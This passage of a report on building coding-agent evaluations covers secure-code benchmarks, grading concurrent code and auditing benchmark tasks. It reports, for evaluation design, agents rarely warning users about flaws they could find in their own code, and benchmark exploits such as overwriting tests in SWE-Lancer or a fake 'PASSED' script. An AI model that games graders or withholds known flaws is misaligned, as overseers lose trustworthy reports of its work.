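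To guard against this problem, Wu and colleagues have a model that has seen the fix check every clause of the request, and then a security expert checks it again. The model and the expert rewrite any clause that requires the flawed version or reveals the fix, so that the request accurately describes both the flawed and the fixed versions.

For the receipts page, the request could be "Let customers download a PDF receipt for a payment." If branch staff may see customers' receipts, the repository should say so. Before any agent attempts the task, the bank should run both sets of hidden tests on four versions of the code:

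| Version | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feature existed | Fail | Fail, because there is no page to test |
| The original, flawed feature | Pass | Fail |
| The fixed feature | Pass | Pass |
| The flawed feature, with the fix pasted in as comments | Pass | Fail |

The last row comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that some existing security tests searched the source code for certain words, so adding a comment with those words was enough to pass.

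### Four outcomes

SecureVibeBench grades functionality by differential testing, which here means running the project's tests on both the agent's code and the developers' patch and comparing the results. The developers' patch introduced the security flaw, so it serves as a reference only for functionality. To grade security, Chen and colleagues run the known exploit against the agent's code and check the code with a static analyser, which looks for risky patterns in source code without running it.

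| Outcome | Matches the developers' patch on the tests | Known exploit | New warnings from the analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | No | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter |
| Correct but vulnerable | Yes | Succeeds | Doesn't matter |
| Correct but suspicious | Yes | Fails | Yes |
| Correct and secure | Yes | Fails | No |

The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure patches for 23.8% of the tasks. Another 22.9% were correct but vulnerable or suspicious, so about half of its working patches were secure. The remaining 53.3% were incorrect. The average rate of correct and secure patches across 15 combinations of scaffold and model was 11.6%. These models date from 2025, so the gap between working and secure code is now more informative than the scores.

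### The picture in October 2026

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* covers 150 vulnerabilities in Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go. They belong to 24 classes in a standard catalogue of weaknesses, such as missing authorisation or out-of-bounds reads. Each vulnerability has three tasks, making 450 in total. The agent has to write the missing functions in the first, the whole files that contained them in the second, and a larger part of the repository, usually up to 8,000 lines, in the third.

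| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure among working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. Each agent had one attempt per task and no network access.

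For the best agents, nearly three-quarters of the working solutions were vulnerable. The share may be different in their everyday code, because every task comes from a place where somebody made a security mistake, and when choosing public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues favoured those with large fixes in large repositories.

Some agents can write secure code more often than their low scores suggest. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for an implementation without plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max gained about 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Hints about the vulnerability hadn't solved the problem in SusVibes, but the models were older. If the bank's standing instructions already ask for secure code, the suite should include those instructions. A second run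 without that request would show how much the bank depends on it.

Pooled over the six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks about exposing private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer checks the bounds of a buffer without being asked, whereas the request never says which data to withhold. It may therefore be unfair to fail an agent for exposing that data. Patir and colleagues include only attacks whose success would be unacceptable in any deployment, which is a sensible rule when requests say nothing about policy. The bank can also test its own policies, provided the agent can find them in the repository.

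Contamination normally raises scores, but it could lower them when the memorized code is insecure. An audit of failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the security flaw. A higher score on private code therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the private tasks were easier.

### Joint and conditional scores

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Its code works in 60 of them, and 24 of those 60 solutions are also secure. Its joint score is 24/100, or 24%, and its conditional score, the share of working solutions that are secure, is 24/60, or 40%. The two are related by

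joint score = share that works × conditional score,

which here is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

A second agent can reverse the order:

| | Works | Works and is secure | Joint score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 60 | 24 | 24% | 40% |
| **Agent B** | 30 | 18 | 18% | 60% |

Agent A completes more tasks securely. But if the bank merged every patch that passed its functional tests, it would merge 36 vulnerable patches from agent A and 12 from agent B. The joint score better measures how much finished work an agent delivers, while the conditional score better measures how far the bank can trust a patch that passes the functional tests.

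Conditional scores are noisier because they come from fewer tasks. The 95% intervals here are roughly 29% to 53% for agent A and 42% to 75% for agent B. The scores also come from different tasks for each agent, and agent B may have produced working code only for tasks that were easy to secure. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both produced working code removes this problem but leaves even fewer tasks.

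Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places this way in the October results, but the gaps are 0.4 points on one measure and 0.1 on the other, small enough to call a tie. Both scored 27.7% on the 271 tasks that all six agents got working. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are a more useful comparison. GLM-5.3's joint score is 3.3 points higher, but their conditional scores are equal, so the difference comes entirely from how often their code works.

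A score for security alone is misleading, because a program that does nothing is usually safe from attack.

### Insecure examples in the surrounding code

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tests a controlled shift by keeping the task fixed and changing only the security of the surrounding code. The secure version of that code serves as the matched control.

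In the first of two experiments, agents wrote a new web backend in a directory that already contained up to five others. The existing backends were unrelated to the task and came in secure and insecure versions. Compared with starting in an empty directory, insecure backends lowered the joint score by an average of 3.4 percentage points across 96 tasks and three agents, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8.

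The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The agent filled in a missing piece of code where a memory-safety flaw had once been, while similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary check or lacked it. Across five agents, security scores averaged 35.4 points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than the models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, also wrote less secure code when the similar code lacked the check.

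Twenty tasks are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely, and Sun and colleagues chose projects that contained similar code to copy from. In the C and C++ tasks, the project only had to build for a solution to count as functional, so 91% is not a realistic joint score. But all five agents' scores moved in the same direction by at least 25 points, which is strong evidence that the effect is real.

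Telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Many developer prompts in Meta's Harvest benchmark include a similar instruction, so such instructions are probably common in real work. Telling agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap, but in the backend experiment it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code.

When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Yet in the final messages of the original sessions, agents rarely warned the user about it, and the highest rate for any of the five agents was 11.8%. If the bank is willing to use an agent that reviews its work before submitting, a suite could test that as a second configuration.

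The bank can build the same comparison from its own repository by editing the code near each task. It should first confirm that the edits don't affect the grader. Sun and colleagues checked that, in both surroundings, the known exploit succeeded on the original flawed code and failed on the fixed code.

### Agents in empty workspaces

DualGauge starts agents in an empty workspace. Each of its 307 tasks is a plain description of a program, with functional and security tests derived from the same description. Agents write each program in Python, C++ and JavaScript. With GPT-5.4, Codex achieved a joint score of 15.6% and OpenHands 6.4%. A single call to the older GPT-5, without a scaffold, scored about 10%.

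More than half of OpenHands' actions only make sense in an existing project, such as listing directories, looking for an instruction file and updating a task list. It also wrote its own tests and stopped when they passed. An empty workspace is unlike the repositories the scaffold was built to navigate, even if the programming is easy for the model.

The low scores partly reflect vague requests. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures from models without a scaffold. In 14 of them, the program did the right computation but took the wrong form, such as a command-line tool instead of a web service. These failures are mostly unlucky guesses about the interface. If the bank includes tasks of this kind, they should specify the interface precisely and leave only the security decisions open.

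### How graders go wrong

**Known exploits.** A known exploit that succeeds shows that the flaw is there, but one that fails rules out only that particular attack. A variation might still work, and the patch may contain a different flaw. An exploit designed for the original code may also never reach the same mistake in a patch with a different structure. Sun and colleagues reduce the risk of missing a variation in their backend tasks by pooling the test inputs for each weakness class and using them on every relevant task.

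A security test can also check the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues found a test in an older benchmark, SALLM, that looks for an expected error message after a forbidden attempt to delete a file, but never checks that the file still exists. A SusVibes test checks for a call to a particular protective function, so it could fail a patch that is secure by other means. For the receipts page, the test should check that the page returns no part of another customer's receipt, and should accept any reasonable refusal.

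A static analyser can find flaws that nobody anticipated, but it raises many false alarms. Chen and colleagues examined a sample of code that their analyser had flagged and found that about 11% was vulnerable, 39% was risky under certain conditions and 50% was harmless. The developers' own patches also triggered warnings. The bank should report flagged patches separately, because counting them all as failures would mostly penalise code that is harmless or risky only under certain conditions.

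DualGauge uses a small model, GPT-5 nano, as a judge to decide from the code and a record of its execution whether an attack succeeded. On 307 human-labelled functional and security cases, about 91% of its passes were correct, and it passed about 89% of the cases that should have passed. Two larger models did about equally well. Accuracy was lower for some kinds of injection flaw, but each had only five or six cases.

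**Expert review.** Security experts can catch flaws that no automatic check covers, but their time is expensive. If judging a patch takes half an hour, two experts need 40 hours to review one attempt at each of the bank's 40 security tasks. To save money, they could review only the suspicious patches and a random sample of those that passed all the automatic checks. If they found flaws in 3 of 20 sampled passes, the true rate among passing patches could be between about 5% and 36%, and the bank should lower its estimate of the agent's security.

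## Grading concurrent code

The bank's payment service keeps a count of the payments it sends. Each request runs in its own thread, a sequence of instructions that can run at the same time as others. To update the count, a thread reads the current value, adds one and writes the result back. Two threads can lose an update:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 | | 0 |
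| 2 | | Reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Writes 1 | | 1 |
| 4 | | Writes 1 | 1 |

Suppose two threads each record a payment by reading a shared count, which starts at 0, and writing back that value plus 1. If both threads read the count before either writes, it ends at 1 even though two payments went out. An interleaving is one possible order of the threads' steps. These two reads and two writes have six interleavings, and four of them lose an update. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings.

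This bug involves a data race, meaning two threads can access the same data at the same time, at least one of them writes, and nothing controls the order. The usual fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Locking the read and the write separately would remove the data race but not the bug, because thread B could still run between thread A's two steps. Each thread has to hold the lock from the read until the write is finished.

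Locks can also cause failures. In a deadlock, one thread holds the lock on the sender's account and waits for the receiver's, while another holds the receiver's and waits for the sender's, so neither ever continues. In starvation, a thread keeps waiting because other threads keep getting the lock first.

### How little a passing test shows

If a bug appears with probability p in each run of a test, and the runs are independent, then n runs find it with probability

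1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Running a test 100 times on the same patch has about a 63% chance of exposing a bug that appears in 1% of runs, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 runs. In *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) used their repair tool, ConFixAgent, to patch programs, then ran each patched program 100 times with random thread scheduling. They also used stronger checks, which was wise because 100 runs alone would miss a 1% bug more than a third of the time.

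Ordinary test runs are unlikely to be independent. The operating system's scheduler decides when each thread runs, and it tends to make similar choices every time on the same machine under the same load. Suppose a bug appears in 10% of runs on one machine in ten, and never on the others. The average rate is 1%, but 300 runs on a single randomly chosen machine would have only about a 10% chance of finding the bug.

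Some bugs also appear only after several unlikely events in a row. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes one in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The engine keeps a list of loaded code blocks and a flag that should be true whenever the list isn't empty. It checks for out-of-bounds memory accesses only when the flag is true. A thread that removes the last block clears the flag just after releasing the lock on the list. If another thread adds a block in that gap, the first thread clears the flag anyway, and the next out-of-bounds access crashes the program. The gap lasts for a single statement, so rerunning an ordinary test might never trigger the bug.

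### CONCUR

A model checker avoids this reliance on luck by working through the interleavings systematically. Wherever more than one thread could run next, it tries each choice in turn. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker called Java PathFinder to grade short programs written by language models.

One concurrency benchmark has 115 Java problems. Of these, 43 are based on a standard textbook, *Java Concurrency in Practice*. A Gemini model wrote three variants of each, and the benchmark includes the 72 that were kept after a manual check. One problem is to write a counter that several threads can safely increment. The prompt limits the number of threads and loop iterations, and requires a single Java 8 file with no outside libraries. The model being tested can't run its program before submitting it.

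Each program first has to compile. Java PathFinder then explores it to at most ten times the depth that the reference solution needs, with a time limit as well. The program passes if it starts more than one thread and the checker reports no deadlock, data race, starvation or uncaught exception. These are the best four of the 23 models:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of three | Data races | Deadlocks | Uncaught exceptions | Checker failed |
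|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% | 7 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% | 5 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The error counts are for the first attempt. The other 19 models solved between 2.6% and 49.6% of the problems in one attempt. Most of them often wrote code that did not compile, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they handle concurrency. All four models in the table are well behind the current frontier.

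The last column counts programs on which Java PathFinder itself crashed or ran out of resources. Huang and colleagues treat these as failures because the checker finishes on the reference solutions, but they acknowledge that such a program may be correct. If all of these programs were correct, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would each have solved 93 problems, and GPT-5's lead of almost ten points would disappear.

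The error counts are only a rough guide. The paper gives a total of 214 uncaught exceptions, but its rows for the 23 models add up to 97, and one model has 123 compilation errors on 115 problems. The paper reports no starvation, but its checker detects only threads that never run between their creation and their end, a very narrow version of the problem.

A more basic weakness is that the language model writes both the code and the `main` method that exercises it. One program, a vehicle tracker, used a thread-safe data structure, but its `main` never started a second thread. Of 23 such single-threaded programs that Huang and colleagues inspected, 19 were designed for concurrent use. The model checker can check only the behavior that `main` triggers, so a suite builder should supply the code that starts the threads and makes them share data.

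To validate the grader, Huang and colleagues examined 115 of the 829 programs that had passed on the first attempt. They confirmed 106 as correct, a precision of 92% (95% interval roughly 86% to 96%). Four of the other nine handled the wrong values, two had threads that never interacted, two ended threads improperly and one had an incomplete class. The audit covered only programs that passed, so it doesn't show how many correct programs the grader rejected.

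### What bounded model checking establishes

A completed search shows that no interleaving of these threads, on these inputs and within the depth limit, triggers an error that the checker looks for. That is much stronger evidence than 300 clean runs, but it leaves several gaps.

The checker can catch a wrong result only if the builder adds an assertion about what the program should compute. In the counter example, the builder can assert that the count is 2 after both threads finish. The checker would then report the lost update even if separate locks had removed the data race. CONCUR's checks also miss livelocks, in which threads keep running but make no progress.

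A test with too few threads can also miss a bug. Huang and colleagues argue that adding threads to their counter wouldn't introduce new kinds of behaviour, which is reasonable for a counter. But suppose the bank's service has a pool of ten database connections, and each payment takes one and then waits for a second. Ten simultaneous payments can each take one connection and wait forever. This deadlock can't happen with fewer than ten, so a check with two threads would never find it.

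Libraries and external services also make concurrent code harder to grade. Li and colleagues excluded ten known bugs from their evaluation because Java PathFinder couldn't find them, and eight of these were from the Java Development Kit, which includes Java's standard library. A real payment service depends on a database with its own locks. The builder can replace the database with a simple stand-in, but the result then holds only if the stand-in behaves like the real database.

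### Choosing a grader

| Grader | What it does | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Runs the same tests many times | Low per run | Bugs that the machine's usual timing doesn't trigger |
| Stress tests | Add threads, heavy load and random delays | Low to moderate | Bugs with a narrow window, and failures that nobody can reproduce |
| Race detector | Watches which threads access which data while the tests run | Tests often run several times slower | Code the tests don't reach, and bugs without a data race |
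| Controlled scheduler | Chooses which thread runs next at selected points | Setup work and many runs | Interleavings it doesn't try within its budget |
| Model checker | Tries every interleaving within set limits | Grows explosively with threads and steps | Larger cases, unsupported code and wrong results that no assertion checks for |

For a small, self-contained program, the best choice is a model checker with a driver and assertions written by the builder. In a repository, a model checker is usually practical only for a component that the builder can isolate. The builder can also run a race detector over the repository's existing tests and add a few hidden tests that force the interleavings that matter most for the task. Stress tests are a useful backup.

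A race detector depends less on luck than repeated runs do, because it can report a race even when the result happens to be correct. However, Li and colleagues cite studies in which most data races were harmless. The builder should compare the race reports for the agent's patch with those for the reference solution, and have an engineer examine any that appear only for the agent's patch.

A controlled scheduler can record its choices and replay a failure exactly. In REINS, by Zhang and colleagues, an agent reads the code, guesses which interleaving would cause a failure, and gives the scheduler a few ordering rules. On the largest of three benchmarks, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best existing technique in the same time. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, and developers have confirmed three of them. REINS checks only for visible failures such as crashes,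 failed assertions and hangs, so it would miss a wrong account balance that causes none of these.

A schedule recorded from the faulty program may not fit an agent's patch, because the patch can change the program's steps. It is safer to control events that every reasonable solution shares, such as money leaving the service.

### Reasoning or access?

An agent may fail a concurrency task because it reasoned badly about the interleavings or because it couldn't see what the running program did. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning on its own by asking 14 models whether C programs of up to 400 lines had a particular kind of error. The models couldn't run any code. On the 50 programs with a data race, they detected between 37% and 97% of the races.

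Strong models can find most races in small visible programs, although length matters even at this scale. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 92.0% of errors of all kinds overall, but only 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. A yes-or-no answer can also be right for the wrong reason. *DRPBench* annotates 549 data races with the variable and line involved, which makes it a stricter benchmark.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) analyses eight incidents in a message-sending service with about 406,000 lines of code. Claude Code could read the whole repository and run the program locally, but a person had to run its queries on the production database. By the time the results came back, the lock that caused the problem might be gone.

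All five concurrency incidents began with a wrong diagnosis, and in all five the agent lacked access to useful runtime evidence. After one deadlock, for example, the application's log cut off the report showing which transactions were waiting for each other, and the agent couldn't read the database's log, which contained the full report. In the three incidents that didn't involve concurrency, the agent didn't lack access to such evidence.

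Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. But the agent made reasoning errors in four of the five concurrency incidents. In one, it went through six wrong explanations for slow message delivery before looking at a limit that had been in the repository's configuration all along. Pinto bases this conclusion mainly on production evidence, rather than further thought, having corrected these errors. The conclusion is plausible, but Pinto directed the agent, classified the incidents alone and had no comparison group. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model, and a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

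Pinto also cites Jain and Purandare (2026), *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, as evidence that frontier models reliably detect races and deadlocks in small programs. The two results are compatible because a model can work out from the code which interleavings are possible, but not which one occurred in a particular run.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of extra information more directly. The benchmark contains 60 real bugs from 13 distributed systems, which run across several machines. Ten models attempted the 31 hardest tasks with only a description of the symptoms, and again with a short bundle of debugging information. The success rate rose from 31.0% to 50.0%.

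This doesn't isolate the effect of access, however, because the bundles could include notes on suspicious code as well as logs and traces. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, so weaker models may have borrowed some of its reasoning. GLM 4.7 gained 38.7 points, while Opus 4.6 gained 12.9. Also, only 11 of the 60 bugs are classed as concurrency hazards. To test access alone, a suite should add raw evidence, such as lock records, without interpretation.

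Repair studies provide little evidence about large repositories. With GPT-4 Turbo, ConFixAgent fixed 76% of bugs on average, compared with 40% for SWE-agent. But the evaluation has only 43 bugs, all from older collections, and 36 of the programs have fewer than 300 lines. It also excludes bugs that Java PathFinder couldn't find, which favours ConFixAgent because it relies on Java PathFinder. Even in these small programs, removing comments and irrelevant code raised ConFixAgent's success rate from 62% to 76%, so finding the relevant code may be a serious obstacle in a repository of 406,000 lines.

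### A concurrency task with a sequential control

None of these studies gives an agent the same repository change in a concurrent and a sequential version, so they don't estimate the shift gap for concurrency. The bank could measure it with the request "Reject a payment if the invoice has already been paid."

In the control, the repository's configuration and documentation specify that the service handles one request at a time. The concurrent version differs only in specifying eight worker processes that handle requests simultaneously. Checking that an invoice is unpaid before each payment is correct in the control, but two concurrent requests could both pass that check. The concurrent version must therefore check the invoice and claim it for payment in one step, such as a database update that succeeds only if the invoice is still unpaid.

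The bank can then build the task in five steps:

1. **Write the ordinary tests.** Both versions use the same hidden tests, which pay invoices one after another and check that the service refuses a second payment.
2. **Force the dangerous interleaving.** In the concurrent version, another hidden test sends two payments for one invoice to different workers. The harness controls the database connection and a fake payment provider, so it can pause the first request after it reads the invoice, and in a separate run just before it pays. After two seconds, the harness releases the request and checks that exactly one payment arrived. The time limit is necessary because a correct patch may make the second request wait for a lock.
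3. **Test for excessive locking.** One lock around the whole service would prevent double payments, but it would also make every customer wait. If the repository says that different invoices must be payable in parallel, a test can hold up one payment and check that another goes through.
4. **Try known good and bad patches.** The tests should accept both a database lock and the conditional update. They should reject the simple check, and also a lock that works within one process but not across all eight. Yan and colleagues had an agent revise each hidden test until it reliably failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct patch, and dropped the task if five rounds weren't enough.
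5. **Look for other bugs.** A race detector, where the language has one, and a stress test can catch mistakes that the forced interleavings don't cover. These runs should use several machines and different loads.

The bank should report how many concurrent patches pass the ordinary tests as well as how many pass all the tests. Suppose the agent solves 30 of 40 controls and 14 of 40 concurrent tasks, a gap of 40 points. If 29 of the concurrent patches pass the ordinary tests, the agent makes the functional change about as often as in the controls, and most of the gap comes from patches that fail only when two requests arrive together. The bank could then repeat the concurrent tasks, giving the agent a log of lock waits from the running service, to see whether the log helps it avoid the bug.

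## Checking that tasks are solvable and correctly graded

Suppose an agent solves 80% of valid tasks whether they are familiar or not, so its true shift gap (the drop from matched controls to unfamiliar tasks) is zero. But 10% of the controls and 30% of the unfamiliar tasks are broken, and no solution can pass them. The agent then scores

- 0.90 × 80% = 72% on the controls
- 0.70 × 80% = 56% on the unfamiliar tasks

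This 16-point gap looks like weak generalisation, but the broken tasks caused all of it.

If broken tasks reject every answer, they create a false gap of s(bᵤ − b꜀) between an agent's scores on the controls and the unfamiliar tasks, where s is the share of valid tasks the agent solves, and b꜀ and bᵤ are the broken shares of the controls and the unfamiliar tasks. Suppose 10% of the controls and 30% of the unfamiliar tasks are broken. An agent that solves 80% of valid tasks would show a false gap of 16 points, and one that solves 40% would show a gap of 8 points, so the stronger agent would seem to generalise worse. Broken tasks that accept every answer can hide a real gap, because they raise the score on the unfamiliar tasks more than on the controls. The stronger agent would then score 82% on the controls and 86% on the unfamiliar tasks.

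Unfamiliar tasks probably have faults more often than familiar ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 38.4% for professional work, and the paper associates high rates with complicated environments and grading. An in-house build tool or a little-used interpreter makes both more complicated. People are also less likely to notice faults in unfamiliar tasks, because they expect agents to fail them. An engineer who sees a strong agent fail an easy Python task will suspect a fault, but the same engineer would expect it to fail a task in the bank's rule language.

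### Two audits by OpenAI

Even familiar Python tasks can have high fault rates. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in at least 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the request never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.
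- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the request didn't ask for. One request describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks because models often failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of all 500. The other 362 tasks may include more faulty ones, including some with tests that are too easy to pass. Three experts had already reviewed every task when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024.

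In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then retracted its recommendation to use the benchmark.

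Scale AI has since revised the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. That is far more than 30%, mostly because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, such as the scripts that run the tests. In one task, the hidden test required an application's name without its `.app` ending, but the instructions never mentioned this. No agent in their audit had solved the task, but all five systems they tried solved it once the instructions included this detail.

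### Six checks

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. No finite set of checks can prove that a task is valid, but six checks catch most of the common faults. The bank should run them in this order, because the first ones take little effort and the later ones are of little use if the first ones fail.

1. **The reference solution passes.** If it doesn't, the environment or the tests are broken. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the environment lacked a program that a test needed. The test runner skipped the test, and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

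2. **The untouched repository and an empty answer fail.** For a bug fix these are the same thing. For a new rule file, the empty answer is a blank file. This check catches tests that don't depend on the requested change. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because those requests are impossible by design and the grader only checks that no booking changed.

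3. **A second, differently designed solution passes.** This catches tests that demand one implementation, such as the one that imports `get_annotation`. The author of the second solution shouldn't have seen the reference solution. After repairing an instruction, Dan and colleagues had another engineer implement it from the text alone, and kept the repair only if the result passed the hidden tests.

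4. **Deliberately wrong solutions fail.** This catches weak tests. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a cache, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. For the bank's two-approver rule, the wrong solutions could include one that demands a second approver for every payment and one that ignores payments of exactly £5,000. Another should attack the grader. Under the original SWE-Bench Pro grader, a script that replaced Python with a program printing "PASSED" got full marks without editing any source code.

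5. **Repeated grading agrees.** The grader should give the same patch the same result every time, on every machine the suite will use. This catches tests that fail at random. As with concurrency bugs, a handful of runs is not enough. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a test that fails 5% of the time, but these are cheap because no agent is involved.

6. **A person with the same documents and tools can solve a sample.** This catches missing information, which the other checks can overlook if everyone involved already knows the rule language. If the person fails, that doesn't prove the task is broken, but someone should find out why. Success on a small sample is also limited evidence. If an engineer solves 10 randomly chosen tasks out of 40, as many as nine of the 40 could still be unsolvable (at 95% confidence).

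The bank should run the same checks on the control tasks and spend as much time on each one. If it closely examined only the unfamiliar rule-language tasks, it would remove more faults from them, and the comparison would be biased in their favour.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Several of these checks also appear in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Zhu, Jin and colleagues based the checklist on earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It has three parts. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers reporting, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and baselines.

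"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applies a checklist to ten popular benchmarks and finds problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. In SWE-Lancer, agents could score 100% without solving any tasks, because they could overwrite the tests in a password-protected archive without the password.

The checklist also recommends investigating surprising results from trial runs. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. Zhu and colleagues investigated and found a shortcut through the test network. The bank should also investigate when an agent fails every task that uses a particular interpreter.

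Self-assessment can be useful if it is candid. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark in which agents try to improve scientific models, assesses the benchmark against the checklist and reports that its main gap is the lack of a baseline from human researchers.

### Reference solutions that stop working

A reference solution can pass on the machine where the task was built and fail elsewhere. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this on three benchmarks that ask agents to make code run faster. They ran each reference patch three times on each of four types of cloud machine and applied the benchmark's own rule for what counts as a real speedup.

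| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Only six of the 740 tasks couldn't be fully run and scored, for reasons such as missing packages or a processor instruction that some machines lack. SWE-Perf's main problem was that its reference patches barely changed the running time. The median change was 0.03%, while measurements of the same patch typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points. If the bank includes a task about speeding up a nightly payment run, the reference solution should shorten the run by much more than its normal variation.

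Under some scoring rules, one faulty task can greatly distort the overall score. SWE-fficiency divides each patch's speedup by the reference patch's and combines these ratios with a harmonic mean, which depends on the sum of their inverses. A patch that matches the reference adds 1 to that sum, while the worst possible result adds 1,000, more than the other 497 tasks would add together if they all matched. In the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight.

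### Agents as auditors

Agents can check every task cheaply. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks with language models cost less than $15. Wang and colleagues' auditor found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had found independently. Agents are therefore useful for deciding which tasks people should check first, but a task may still be faulty when an agent finds nothing wrong with it.

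Agents can also find bugs that good tests miss. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used five agents to write new tests for problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Of 20,375 programs that the official tests had accepted, at least 906 turned out to be wrong.

One agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures, but Xie and colleagues withdrew 140 of them after checking. In 125 cases, when more accepted programs were put to a vote, the majority agreed with the program under suspicion. The other 15 were rounding differences. They also threw out failures on inputs that the problem statement doesn't allow. The bank needs the same safeguard, because a test that sends an impossible payment can't show whether a patch is correct.

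Models can also make the same mistake. On a second set of contest problems, Xie and colleagues found 15 test inputs for which several model-written programs gave the same wrong answer and outvoted the correct answer. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that an expected answer is right, especially if the models come from the same family.

Using a model to validate the tasks it is tested on adds other problems. If the model misreads a request, it may write a hidden test with the same misreading and then pass it. When asked to explain a failure, it may wrongly attribute the failure to a flaw in the task. Using the model this way also sends the hidden tests and the reference solution to its developer's servers.

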